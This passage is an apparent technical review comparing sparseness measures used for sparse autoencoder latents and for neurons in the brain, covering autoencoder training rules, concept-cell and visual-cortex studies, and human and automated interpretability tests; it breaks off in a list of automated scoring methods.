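Average L0 and average density count the same active entries, L0 per input and density per latent. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents and an average L0 of 32 therefore has an average density of 1 in 4,096, whatever its latents respond to. For a fixed number of latents, a lower average L0 always means a lower average density, so reporting both adds no information.

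The three matrices differ in how L0 and density spread around their averages. In the single-unit matrix, L0 is 1 on every input, but the densities are 1, 0, 0 and 0. In the single-input matrix, every density is ¼, but L0 is 4 on one input and 0 on the others. Telling all three apart requires both the distribution of L0 over inputs and the distribution of density over units.

### The measures neuroscientists use

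Neuroscientists usually score rows and columns with the Treves–Rolls index, the squared mean response divided by the mean squared response:

$$a=\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_{j} c_j\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_{j} c_j^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of units for a row and the number of inputs for a column. Rolls and Tovee (1995) used the index for single nerve cells, and Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, give it for both rows and columns. If $k$ of $n$ entries are active at equal strength, $a$ is $k/n$, so for a column it is a graded version of density. Lower values of $a$ mean sparser responses, and it ranges from $1/n$ for a single active entry to 1 when all entries are equal. For exponentially distributed responses, with many weak ones and few strong ones, $a$ is 0.5.

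The neuroscientists Vinje and Gallant reversed and stretched the index so that it runs from 0 for equal entries to 1 for a single active one:

$$S=\frac{1-a}{1-1/n}$$

Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, use this form for both rows and columns, while *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* uses plain $1-a$ for both. The difference is negligible for a million tokens but matters for a recording from a dozen cells.

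Activity sparseness, a simpler measure for rows, is the share of units that are inactive on an input, or $1-L_0/N$. The activity of nerve cells and many model units is seldom exactly zero, so the measure needs a threshold for "active". Berkes and colleagues set it at one standard deviation for their model. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) point out in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that a higher threshold gives a higher score.

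| | Identity | Single-unit | Single-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average L0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average density | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average activity sparseness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Population sparseness (average $S$ of rows) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lifetime sparseness (average $S$ of columns) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Activity sparseness does not separate the matrices because it is L0 in another form, while $S$ does because it divides by the amount of activity in each row or column before averaging. Like other ratio measures, $S$ is undefined for an all-zero list, so the table leaves out silent rows and dead columns. Berkes and colleagues likewise discard moments when no cell fires. In an autoencoder, this convention hides dead latents because the lifetime average then covers only latents that activate.

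### How these measures relate to Hoyer and the six criteria

The Treves–Rolls index is closely related to the Hoyer measure. Since the mean is $L_1/n$ and the mean square is $L_2^2/n$, $a$ equals $L_1^2/(nL_2^2)$, and therefore $L_1/L_2=\sqrt{na}$. Substituting this into Hoyer's formula gives

$$\text{Hoyer}=\frac{\sqrt n-\sqrt{na}}{\sqrt n-1}=\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt n-1}\left(1-\sqrt a\right)$$

For vectors of the same length, Hoyer, $1-a$ and $S$ all fall as $a$ rises, so they rank the vectors identically. For [0, 1, 3, 5], $a$ is 0.579, $1-a$ is 0.421, $S$ is 0.562 and Hoyer is 0.479. Reporting more than one of these measures adds nothing to a comparison of layers of equal width.

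Hoyer and $1-a$ can rank vectors of different lengths in opposite orders. One active unit out of four scores 1 on Hoyer and 0.75 on $1-a$. Ten equally active units out of a hundred score 0.76 on Hoyer and 0.90 on $1-a$. This matters for any comparison between population and lifetime sparseness, because rows and columns rarely have the same length.

Hurley and Rickard did not include $1-a$ among their fifteen measures, but it belongs to the family that Maronidis and colleagues found to meet all six criteria. A direct proof needs only the three independent ones:

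- Robin Hood: moving an amount $\alpha$ from a larger entry $x$ to a smaller entry $y$ leaves the mean unchanged and lowers the sum of squares by $2\alpha(x-y-\alpha)$. This is positive when $\alpha$ is less than half the gap, so $a$ rises and $1-a$ falls.
- Scaling: multiplying every entry by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of $a$ by the square of that constant, which cancels.
- Cloning: joining a vector to a copy of itself changes neither the mean nor the mean square.

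The stretched version $S$ fails the Cloning and Babies criteria for the same reasons as Hoyer. For example, cloning [0, 1, 3, 5] lowers $S$ from 0.562 to 0.482.

### What Willmore and Tolhurst found

Neuroscientists argued that efficient codes should have few neurons active at a time, which is a claim about population sparseness (rows), but they supported it with the kurtosis of single neurons' responses, which measures lifetime sparseness (columns). Willmore and Tolhurst (2001), in *Characterizing the Sparseness of Neural Codes*, tested whether lifetime sparseness could stand in for population sparseness.

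Researchers simulated several biologically inspired codes for natural images and measured population sparseness in three ways: kurtosis across units, the Treves–Rolls index and activity sparseness. The three measures agreed closely. Lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness across the codes, and the researchers concluded that it gives no information about population sparseness. Codes built from Gabor-like filters, which respond to small striped patches much as cells in the visual cortex do, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. Principal components, the standard dense method, produced the highest population sparseness.

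That last result is less strange than it looks. Principal components have very unequal variances, so a few units carry most of the activity on nearly every image. Suppose a code has many independent units in four equal groups, and each unit's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, 4, 2 or 1, depending on its group. Kurtosis in its usual statistical form, with the factor of $N$, is 3 for a bell curve of any width, so every unit has a lifetime kurtosis of 3. A row mixes wide and narrow curves, and its kurtosis is

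$$3\times\frac{\text{mean of }\sigma^4}{(\text{mean of }\sigma^2)^2}=3\times\frac{1092.25}{21.25^2}\approx 7.3$$

The rows look sparse because the same strong units stand out in each one, as in the single-unit matrix but to a lesser degree. Dividing each unit's responses by their standard deviation lowers the row kurtosis to 3 and leaves lifetime kurtosis unchanged. Rescaling units can therefore change population sparseness without changing what the units respond to.

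Rankings of particular codes by sparseness are also fragile. Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst found in *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding* that the Olshausen–Field code was somewhat sparser than principal components, but by less than they expected, and that image preprocessing and filter size both affected the scores. The 2001 result shows that lifetime and population sparseness can differ in plausible codes, but the lack of correlation was found only in the codes tested and may not hold for others.

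Average lifetime and population sparseness must be equal if the units' responses are uncorrelated and share a common scale. Rolls and Treves state only the first condition, but the units in the bell-curve example are fully independent and the two values are still 3 and 7.3. The recordings that Rolls and Treves cite for the agreement met the common-scale condition because the experimenters had first scaled every neuron to the same mean firing rate.

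### Measuring whether units share the work

Average lifetime and population sparseness reveal little about whether different inputs activate different units. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) simulated the responses of 100 units to 10,000 stimuli. In one version, each stimulus activated a new random set of units. In the other, every stimulus produced the same pattern. Population sparseness, measured by kurtosis, was 1.705 in both.

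To separate the two versions, they averaged the correlations between the rows for every pair of stimuli and called the result the pseudosparseness index. It was 0 when the sets were random and 1 when the pattern never changed. The single-unit matrix also scores 1. The identity matrix scores −⅓, and larger identity matrices score closer to 0. In recordings from monkey cortex, the index was between 0.59 and 0.98.

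The single-input matrix has a counterpart in a model of how visual cells develop. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, trained 256 model neurons on photographs using a rule by which each neuron learned independently. Individual neurons responded sparsely, but most of them responded best to similar stripes in similar orientations, so they were active together and left much of the image unrepresented. When the neurons inhibited one another, they responded as a group to a wider range of patterns. A person might have found each of the original neurons easy to describe but still learned very little from examining all 256.

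For this reason Willmore and colleagues also report dispersal, a measure of how evenly the variation in responses is spread across units. They divide each unit's standard deviation by the largest one and add up the results. With standard deviations of 8, 4, 2 and 1, dispersal is 15/8, or about 1.9, out of a possible 4. Dispersal can detect the uneven use of units in principal components, but not duplication, because the identity and single-input matrices both score 4.

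### What each autoencoder constrains

Modern autoencoders differ in whether they limit activity by row, by column or only in total, and this determines what kinds of latents they can have. An L1 penalty acts on the total, so it is the same for all three matrices, which each total 4. Only the reconstruction error can rule out the single-unit matrix, whose identical rows don't distinguish between inputs. But in a larger code, an always-on latent may add little reconstruction error, and so may a dead one if other latents compensate for it.

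*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 for every row but doesn't limit any column, so with $k=1$ it allows both the identity matrix and the single-unit matrix.

A latent that never makes the top $k$ receives no training signal from the reconstruction, so it tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents had not fired in 10 million tokens. They reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss, which trains the most promising dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. These changes make dead latents less likely but don't alter which matrices TopK allows.

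By the density identity, if 90% of the latents are dead and $k$ stays the same, the remaining latents must on average be active ten times as often as they would be if none were dead. Some latents can also be always on. With 2,048 latents and $k=512$, average density has to be 25%, and Gao and colleagues report that many latents were active extremely often.

When $k$ is smaller, a TopK autoencoder keeps fewer latents active per input, so rare latents have fewer chances to activate. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that sparser TopK autoencoders took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never finished reviving them.

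Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax the limit on rows by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations anywhere in a batch of $n$ inputs. This fixes only the average L0, so with four inputs and $k=1$ it allows all three matrices. Their autoencoder activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It activated very few on the marker at the start of a text, which carries little information.

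After training, BatchTopK uses one fixed threshold to decide which latents are active, so an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch. Average L0 can then drift on text unlike the training data. BatchTopK keeps the auxiliary loss because its selection rule doesn't prevent dead latents. In tests on synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15 even with that loss. These latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, so "dead" here means a lifetime density below a chosen cutoff.

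Limits on columns are at least a decade older than BatchTopK. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) describes a model that keeps only the largest few percent of each unit's activations across the batch. At 5%, a unit is active on five inputs out of a hundred. This allows the identity and single-input matrices but not the single-unit one. Every unit is active on some inputs in each batch but not all of them, so none can die or stay on constantly, although one input may activate many units and another none. This guarantee holds only during training, because Makhzani and Frey switch the limit off at test time.

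They also varied the limit on images of handwritten digits. A loose limit gave small local fragments, a tighter one gave longer pen strokes, and a very tight one gave features too global to divide a digit into parts. They judged the features by eye, without a panel of judges, but the results suggest that more lifetime sparsity can help up to a point and then hurt.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) applied the column limit to a language model. "Feature choice" gives each latent a quota of tokens in the batch, while "mutual choice" limits only the total number of activations, as BatchTopK does. Even with 34 million latents, feature choice left none dead, because the quota requires every latent to activate.

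Equal quotas worked poorly, however. Latent densities in existing autoencoders roughly follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, with a few latents very common and most rare. Quotas that follow this distribution recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal ones, but they again allow latents that are nearly always active. With 6,144 latents, 0.8% of them active on the average token, and the constants Ayonrinde fitted, the formula assigns the most common latent to about 94% of all tokens.

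| Rule in training | What it fixes | Can latents be dead? | Can latents be always on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | active latents per input | yes | yes |
| BatchTopK, mutual choice | total activity in a batch | yes | yes |
| Winner-take-all, feature choice with equal quotas | active inputs per latent | no | no |
| Feature choice with Zipf quotas | active inputs per latent, by rank | no | nearly |

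A quota can also make a latent harder to understand. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data. A shuffled batch of 1,536 tokens from that data, the batch size Ayonrinde used, would contain two Arabic tokens on average, and about 14% of batches would contain none. In those batches, a latent for Arabic would have to fire on something else to fill its quota. Ayonrinde therefore recommends large batches. Zylberberg and DeWeese's visual-cortex model applies a softer lifetime constraint, adjusting each unit's firing threshold until its long-run average rate reaches a target. A unit can then stay silent for a while if its subject doesn't come up, but all units still share the same target even though some subjects are rarer than others.

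Sparse filtering, which Ngiam and colleagues proposed in 2011, combines sparse rows with even use of units. It replaces each response with its absolute value, smoothed so that it never reaches zero. It then scales every column to the same $L_2$ norm, scales every row to an $L_2$ norm of 1, and minimises the sum of the rows' $L_1$ norms. The identity matrix gives a total of about 4. In the single-unit matrix, scaling the columns raises the three dead units' tiny responses to the level of the live one, so every row becomes flat and the total is 8, the maximum. The single-input matrix also scores 8, because scaling the rows raises the silent inputs' tiny responses to the level of the active input's.

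Sparse filtering is the only method here whose sparsity objective ranks the identity matrix above the other two. It requires all units to have equal energy, but their densities can differ. A unit active on 0.13% of inputs can match the energy of one active on 5% by responding about six times as strongly, so a rare subject can still have its own unit.

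## Do sparsely firing neurons in the brain stand for things people recognise?

Some sparsely firing neurons do stand for things people recognise. In the human medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory, researchers have found cells that respond to one familiar person and to almost nothing else tested. But cells in the visual cortex can be about as sparse and respond only to a fragment of a curve, and cells that respond to faces can have fairly dense activity.

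### Concept cells

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to locate the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the patient saw three to eight different pictures of each person, landmark, animal or object that had made a unit respond. A unit in these recordings is either one cell or several that the electrode can't tell apart. It counted as responsive if at least one picture raised its firing more than five standard deviations above baseline and produced at least two spikes (nerve impulses).

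Of 993 units, 132 were responsive, and these responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures. One hippocampal unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but hardly at all for the other 80, which included pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

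To check that such cases weren't due to chance, the researchers calculated how well each unit's firing separated pictures of one subject from all the others. A score of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 is perfect. A unit passed if its score beat those for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, with a median score of 0.94. This comes close to a test of interpretability, because a label that anyone can understand predicts when the unit fires. However, the label has to reflect what the patient thinks the picture shows. One unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and would seem polysemantic to anyone who didn't know that the patient took both buildings for the Sydney Opera House.

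A unit that responds to very few pictures isn't necessarily a concept cell. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture. Only 86 of them (27%) also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. The other 228 were just as selective among pictures, but they may have responded to something visual in the picture instead of its subject. Those units could still be meaningful, but selectivity alone can't identify the units that respond to a concept across formats.

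Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell was a "grandmother cell", one that stands for only one thing. Eight of their 51 units responded to two subjects. They had also found pictures that excited these cells within about half an hour of testing, which would be very lucky if each cell responded to only one of the thousands of subjects a person knows. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a later example, a hippocampal neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg.

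### How sampling changes the estimate

The 2.8% average covers only the units that responded to at least one picture. With about 89 pictures in a session, a responsive unit can't score below 1.1% (1 in 89), however selective it is. Counting the 861 unresponsive units as zero lowers the average to about 0.4%. The percentage also counts pictures rather than subjects, so the Aniston unit scores 8% for responding to one person.

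In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues tried to correct for the silent units. Using 1,425 units from 34 sessions, they calculated which densities (shares of stimuli to which a unit responds) were consistent with the number of pictures that drew any response. Their average estimate was 0.54% with a response threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with three. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so at 0.54% each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. If those objects have nothing in common, a cell that seems to respond only to Jennifer Aniston in a session with 90 pictures could be highly polysemantic.

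These estimates could be too high or too low. An electrode may have over a hundred neurons within range but usually picks up only one to five, because most are silent during the session, so the true density may be much lower. Researchers also choose celebrities and family members whom the patient knows well, and these may excite more cells than unfamiliar subjects. But some silent cells may have nothing to do with recognising objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, their estimate at the stricter threshold rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

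They also assumed that every cell has the same density, which fits their own results poorly. At a density of 0.54%, a typical session should have had 16 responsive units, but the average was 8. Together, those 8 responded to 16 different pictures, an average of at least two each, while the calculation predicted 1.3.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, dropped the assumption. They used another group's recordings of 1,194 hippocampal units, from patients who saw an average of 97 images. If all units share a density $\alpha$, the chance that a unit responds to exactly $k$ of $S$ images is

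$$P(k)=\binom{S}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{S-k}$$

The best single value for all units is a response to 0.26% of images. The alternative is a mixture of two distributions, in which about 6% of units respond to 2.6% of images and the other 94% respond to only 0.1%. With 97 images, these values give the following predictions.

| Images that excited the unit | Units observed | Predicted with one density | Predicted with two densities |
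|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

A single density can't explain both the large number of silent units and the large number that respond to three or more images. Under the two-population model, about 99 of the 113 units that responded once come from the very sparse group, and about nine in ten of that group never respond during a session.

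These recordings therefore give three different estimates of how sparse the hippocampus is. Responsive units respond to 1.8% of images on average, the average across all units is 0.26%, and the typical unit responds to about 0.1%. Assuming again that a person knows 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a typical unit would respond to 10 to 30 of them. Testing this directly would require thousands of pictures per cell.

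The existence of two populations is less certain than the wide spread of densities. The two-population model also fits the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input, but it fits the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex badly. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015) replaces the two groups with one continuous range of densities and reports a better model with two parameters instead of three. Testing neurons with more pictures might settle the matter. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, which presents an earlier version of the two-population model, predicts that 500 stimuli would reveal a clear gap between units with one response and those with many.

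### Face cells and the choice of baseline

Cells in the visual cortex usually have more graded responses. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, studied 14 neurons in the temporal visual cortex of two macaques. They showed the macaques 23 faces and 45 other images, mostly natural scenes. They included only neurons that responded more than twice as strongly to their best face as to their best non-face. A person could easily label these neurons "face", partly because the experimenters selected them for responding to faces.

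Even so, the neurons did not fire very sparsely. Their Treves–Rolls index, which is lower for sparser responses, averaged 0.65, the same as for an on-off neuron that responds to 65% of the images. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate before calculating the index, the average fell to 0.33.

Subtracting the baseline firing rate can change the index even more. Suppose a neuron fires at 2 spikes per second for 99 pictures and at 20 for one other. The mean rate is 2.18 and the mean squared rate is 7.96, so the index is 2.18² / 7.96, or 0.60. Subtracting the baseline of 2 leaves a response to only one picture, and the index drops to 0.01. Magyar and Collins warn that, for cells with occasional strong responses, the index may mostly reflect their more common weak responses.

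Rolls and Tovee nevertheless prefer absolute firing rates. Downstream neurons receive all of a cell's spikes, including the spontaneous ones, so the absolute rate determines how many memories a network can store without interference. Subtracting the spontaneous rate also discards information when a neuron fires below it, because negative values are set to zero. But changes from baseline are a more natural measure for someone trying to identify what a neuron responds to, since steady firing gives no clue.

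The index also depends on the choice of images. A perfect on-off face detector would score 0.34 on this set, where 23 of the 68 images show faces, and 0.01 on a set with one face per hundred images, but it would be equally easy to label in both cases. The neurons Rolls and Tovee recorded weren't such detectors, because they also responded differently to different faces. Over the faces alone, their index after subtraction averaged 0.60, whereas a detector that responded equally to all faces would score 1.

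These differences carry some information about identity. Identifying one of 20 faces takes about 4.3 bits, and a single neuron supplied 0.39 bits on average, compared with 0.07 bits for 20 non-face images. It therefore takes many neurons to tell which face a monkey saw, although one neuron can suggest that it saw a face. By contrast, the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that the activity of a few cells in that region can reveal which person a patient is looking at, but usually not which picture of that person.

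### How sparse is the visual cortex?

Researchers have tested sparse coding most thoroughly in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where each neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field called its receptive field. For *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 in awake macaques. When the image extended beyond a neuron's receptive field, as a natural scene does, individual neurons became more selective, activity across the population became sparser, and pairs of neurons became much less correlated. These results fit the idea that V1 represents scenes efficiently.

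In 2011, Willmore, Mazer and Gallant examined three assumptions behind that idea. The first is that a code with high lifetime sparseness needs few spikes. But multiplying every firing rate by ten produces ten times as many spikes without changing a scale-free sparseness index. The second is that lifetime-sparse codes are also population-sparse, but the study showed that the two properties are not necessarily correlated. The third is that the brain maximises lifetime sparseness. If it did, sparseness would probably rise from V1 through the later visual areas V2 and V4, but it did not in macaques viewing natural images. Responses in all three areas roughly followed an exponential distribution, which carries the most information for a given average firing rate. The brain may therefore limit its average activity and make that activity as informative as possible, without maximising sparseness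 for its own sake.

Most of the early evidence came from recording a few neurons at a time, so researchers had to infer population sparseness. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured it directly in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*. They used a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active to image 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another while the monkeys viewed 2,250 natural images. On average, an image drove 6 of the 1,225 neurons (0.49%) above half of their strongest response. In the second monkey, the share was 0.42%.

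They also report that the average neuron exceeded half its maximum response for 0.49% of images in the first monkey and 0.41% in the second. They take the match between these figures and the average percentage of neurons active per image as a sign that lifetime and population sparseness go together. But both averages are calculated from the same entries of the activation matrix, so they would match however the neurons responded. The threshold also depends on the set of images. Adding images can raise a neuron's maximum but not lower it, so its responses to the earlier images become less likely to exceed half the maximum.

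Weaker responses also carry information about the image. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey had seen from the activity of all the neurons. It was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, against 0.04% by chance. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses to each image, accuracy fell by about half, to 28% and 21%. Removing only those responses also cut accuracy by about half. To reach 99% of full accuracy, the decoder needed the top 40% of responses in one monkey and the top 30% in the other. Describing an image only by the few neurons that respond most strongly to it therefore misses much of what the population represents.

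One neuron in V1 fired most when its receptive field covered the lower rim of a cat's eye. Tests with artificial patterns showed that it preferred a particular curve, not cats or eyes. Its neighbours are active on about 0.5% of images, close to the 0.54% that Waydo and colleagues estimated for medial temporal cells. The two figures use different thresholds, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a density of about 0.5% isn't enough to tell whether a neuron responds to a curve or to a celebrity.

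Lehky and colleagues doubt that much of this sparseness is genuine. Their pseudosparseness index is near zero when each image activates a different set of neurons. It was between 0.59 and 0.78 in V1 and 0.97 in the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements. In one monkey, the V1 neurons most active for striped gratings also tended to be the most active for natural images. Across all 66 recorded neurons, the average responses to the two kinds of stimulus had a correlation of 0.987.

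According to their model, the main cause is that neurons differ in their spontaneous activity. A neuron with a high baseline stands out for every image, like an always-on latent in an autoencoder, so its activity carries little information about any of them. This may explain why their result differs from that of Tang and colleagues, who measured changes in fluorescence relative to baseline and so removed much of the steady activity. The number of neurons sampled also affects the result. Kurtosis is above zero for a sparse population. For gratings, the kurtosis of V1 activity was about 2.2 with 66 neurons but −0.7 in samples of 10, because a small sample rarely includes the few very active neurons that make a population look sparse.

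### Sparseness during learning

Berkes and colleagues found that activity in the visual system of ferrets became less sparse with age, whereas we might expect it to grow sparser with experience if the system learns to represent scenes sparsely. They studied 15 ferrets that watched scenes from a film at ages from about 29 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days. Lifetime, population and activity sparseness all fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79. The neurons also became more dependent on one another, which probably explains the fall in population sparseness.

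A second test used anaesthesia. In a sparse coding model, several combinations of units can usually explain an image, and the units compete to settle on a sparse one. For example, if two units must satisfy $x_1+1.3x_2=2$, many mixtures work, but the sparse solutions are $x_1=2$ alone or $x_2=1.54$ alone. Weakening the connections between units reduces this competition and makes activity less sparse. Anaesthesia disrupts such connections in the cortex while leaving most of the input from the eyes intact, so it should reduce sparseness if the cortex works the same way, but in three rats deeper anaesthesia increased sparseness.

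The anaesthesia result may also be explained by a drop in the overall firing rate, which anaesthesia also caused. If every neuron loses the same amount of activity, the index shows greater sparseness even if the way the neurons compete hasn't changed.

Zylberberg and DeWeese showed that the ferret result doesn't rule out sparse coding either. In their model of V1, units inhibit one another and adjust their thresholds to approach a target firing rate. They started one simulation with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so the units fired less than the target. As training lowered the thresholds, activity became less sparse on all three measures Berkes and colleagues used. When they started with low thresholds and weak inhibition, activity became sparser. Both simulations ended with similar sparseness and receptive fields that closely resembled those of real V1 neurons. A mature network can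 therefore have a sparse code even if its activity became less sparse as it learned.

The original Olshausen–Field model behaved the same way. If its components start out very small, rebuilding an image takes large activations. These incur a high sparsity penalty, which switches off the units that contribute least, so the untrained network looks sparse. As the components grow, smaller activations are enough and more units can stay active. Starting with large components reverses the trend.

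The receptive fields in these simulations began as random noise and became small oriented patterns that a person can easily describe. In some runs, sparseness fell as the units became more recognisable. Anyone using sparseness to measure interpretability in those runs would have wrongly concluded that training was making the units less interpretable.

### Do a neuron's preferred images belong together?

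Most of these researchers wanted to know either whether the brain represents the world efficiently or how selectively a neuron responds. They rarely asked people whether the images that excite a neuron have anything in common. In the concept-cell experiments, the researchers chose the categories in advance, while Tang and colleagues themselves looked at the neurons' preferred images. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues are an exception because they also applied an automated measure of interpretability to brain data.

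Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. They recorded neurons in macaque V1 and V4, trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses, and used it to estimate its responses to 1.2 million photographs. They measured lifetime sparseness by skewness, which is high when a few images produce much stronger responses than the rest. The neurons ranged continuously from sparse to non-sparse, and the non-sparse ones tended to have higher baseline firing rates.

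For each non-sparse neuron, the ten photographs with the strongest predicted responses were compared using DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. These photographs were significantly more alike than random ones for all 168 non-sparse neurons in V4 and for 293 of 315 in V1. The photographs that excited a neuron least also tended to resemble one another. Many of these neurons fire above baseline for one kind of pattern and below it for another, so a full description of them must include both.

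A neuron can thus have low lifetime sparseness and still respond most strongly to images that look alike. But the test covers only the ten images, out of 1.2 million, that excite each neuron most, and a neuron might respond moderately to far more varied images. Karantzas and colleagues also left the sparse neurons out of this test, so it can't show whether the images those neurons prefer look any more alike.

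In a separate analysis, they compared sparse and non-sparse V4 neurons. They predicted a neuron's response to about 200,000 images from how closely each image resembled the neuron's most and least exciting ones. These predictions explained 23% of the variation in responses for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. The difference may be partly due to the method, because a straight-line fit suits a neuron with graded responses better than one that is nearly silent for most images.

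## How can human interpretability be measured?

Most tests of interpretability measure how much better than chance a judge can distinguish inputs that strongly activate a unit from inputs that don't. The tests differ mainly in which inputs they compare and whether the judge is a person or a model.

### Word intrusion

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) tested whether topic models, which group the words of a text collection into topics, find topics that make sense to people. In one test, word intrusion, the experimenter takes the five most probable words in a topic, adds an intruder that is improbable there but probable in another topic, and shuffles all six (summarised in Mayhew, 2013). A person then tries to find the intruder, with a one in six chance of guessing correctly.

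Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) applied the test to word vectors in *SPINE*, using dimensions in place of topics. Each question contained the four words with the highest values on a dimension and one intruder, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The intruder had to be in the bottom half of that dimension and in the top 10% of at least one other. The second condition excluded words that would stand out only because they have no high value on any dimension. A question might contain *villages*, *hamlet*, *villagers*, *huts* and *algebra*. Three crowd workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. If all three disagreed, the researchers picked one of their answers at random.

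A high score means the top words have a theme that the intruder doesn't share. The score doesn't cover the thousands of words further down the list. The majority vote also raises scores. If each worker finds the intruder 60% of the time and spreads wrong answers evenly, the vote is right 72% of the time, so scores from a vote aren't comparable with those from single judges.

Dense GloVe vectors, a standard set of word vectors, scored 22.97%, close to chance. Yet all three workers agreed on 22% of the questions and at least two agreed on 76%, whereas independent guessing would give 4% and 52%. The workers often picked the same word, but it usually wasn't the intruder. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a dimension is interpretable.

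Each dimension had only one question, so its result was either right or wrong, and about one in five meaningless dimensions would pass by chance. One question per dimension is enough to compare methods over 300 dimensions, but it doesn't reliably show which individual dimensions people understand.

### The two-choice image task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) developed a similar task for image networks in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, and the participant chooses the one they think activates the unit more strongly. A participant who guesses at random would be correct about 50% of the time.

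In the main experiment, ten people judged units in Inception V1. They were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images generated to excite the unit. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance, so they must have learned what the unit responds to from the references. With a single strongly activating photograph as the reference, accuracy was 73%. Experts did no better than lay people.

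A unit can get a high score even if participants couldn't name what excites it, because they can also succeed by recognising what the weakest images have in common and choosing the other photograph.

The task also covers very little of a unit's behaviour, because the new photographs come from the extremes too. Later studies used a version whose 20 questions draw on the 200 images that activate a unit most and the 200 that activate it least, out of about a million. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the task to compare nine networks, with about 30 people judging each unit. With 30 answers, the standard error is still about 7 percentage points for a unit on which people answer correctly 80% of the time.

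### Ratings on a scale

A simpler approach is to show people a unit's strongest inputs and ask them to rate how clear the unit is, for instance from 1 to 5. A rating can capture partial coherence, such as when seven of a unit's ten images show dogs. But a rating can't be checked against a correct answer, and two people may use the scale differently. In Borowski and colleagues' study, participants' impressions of the synthetic images varied greatly, even though the images clearly helped them choose correctly.

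Ratings may be more useful alongside a task with a correct answer. In one experiment, participants rated their confidence on a three-point scale after each choice. When they chose correctly, they were very confident much more often with photographs than with synthetic images. Confidence ratings can therefore distinguish between units that people judge equally accurately.

### Describing a unit and predicting its activity

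Researchers usually use language models to judge how interpretable autoencoder latents are. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the standard procedure. One model reads texts that activate a unit and writes a short description. Another model, given only the description and new text, predicts where the unit will be active. The automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

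There are three common versions:

- In simulation, the model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
- In detection, the model decides whether a passage activates the unit anywhere.
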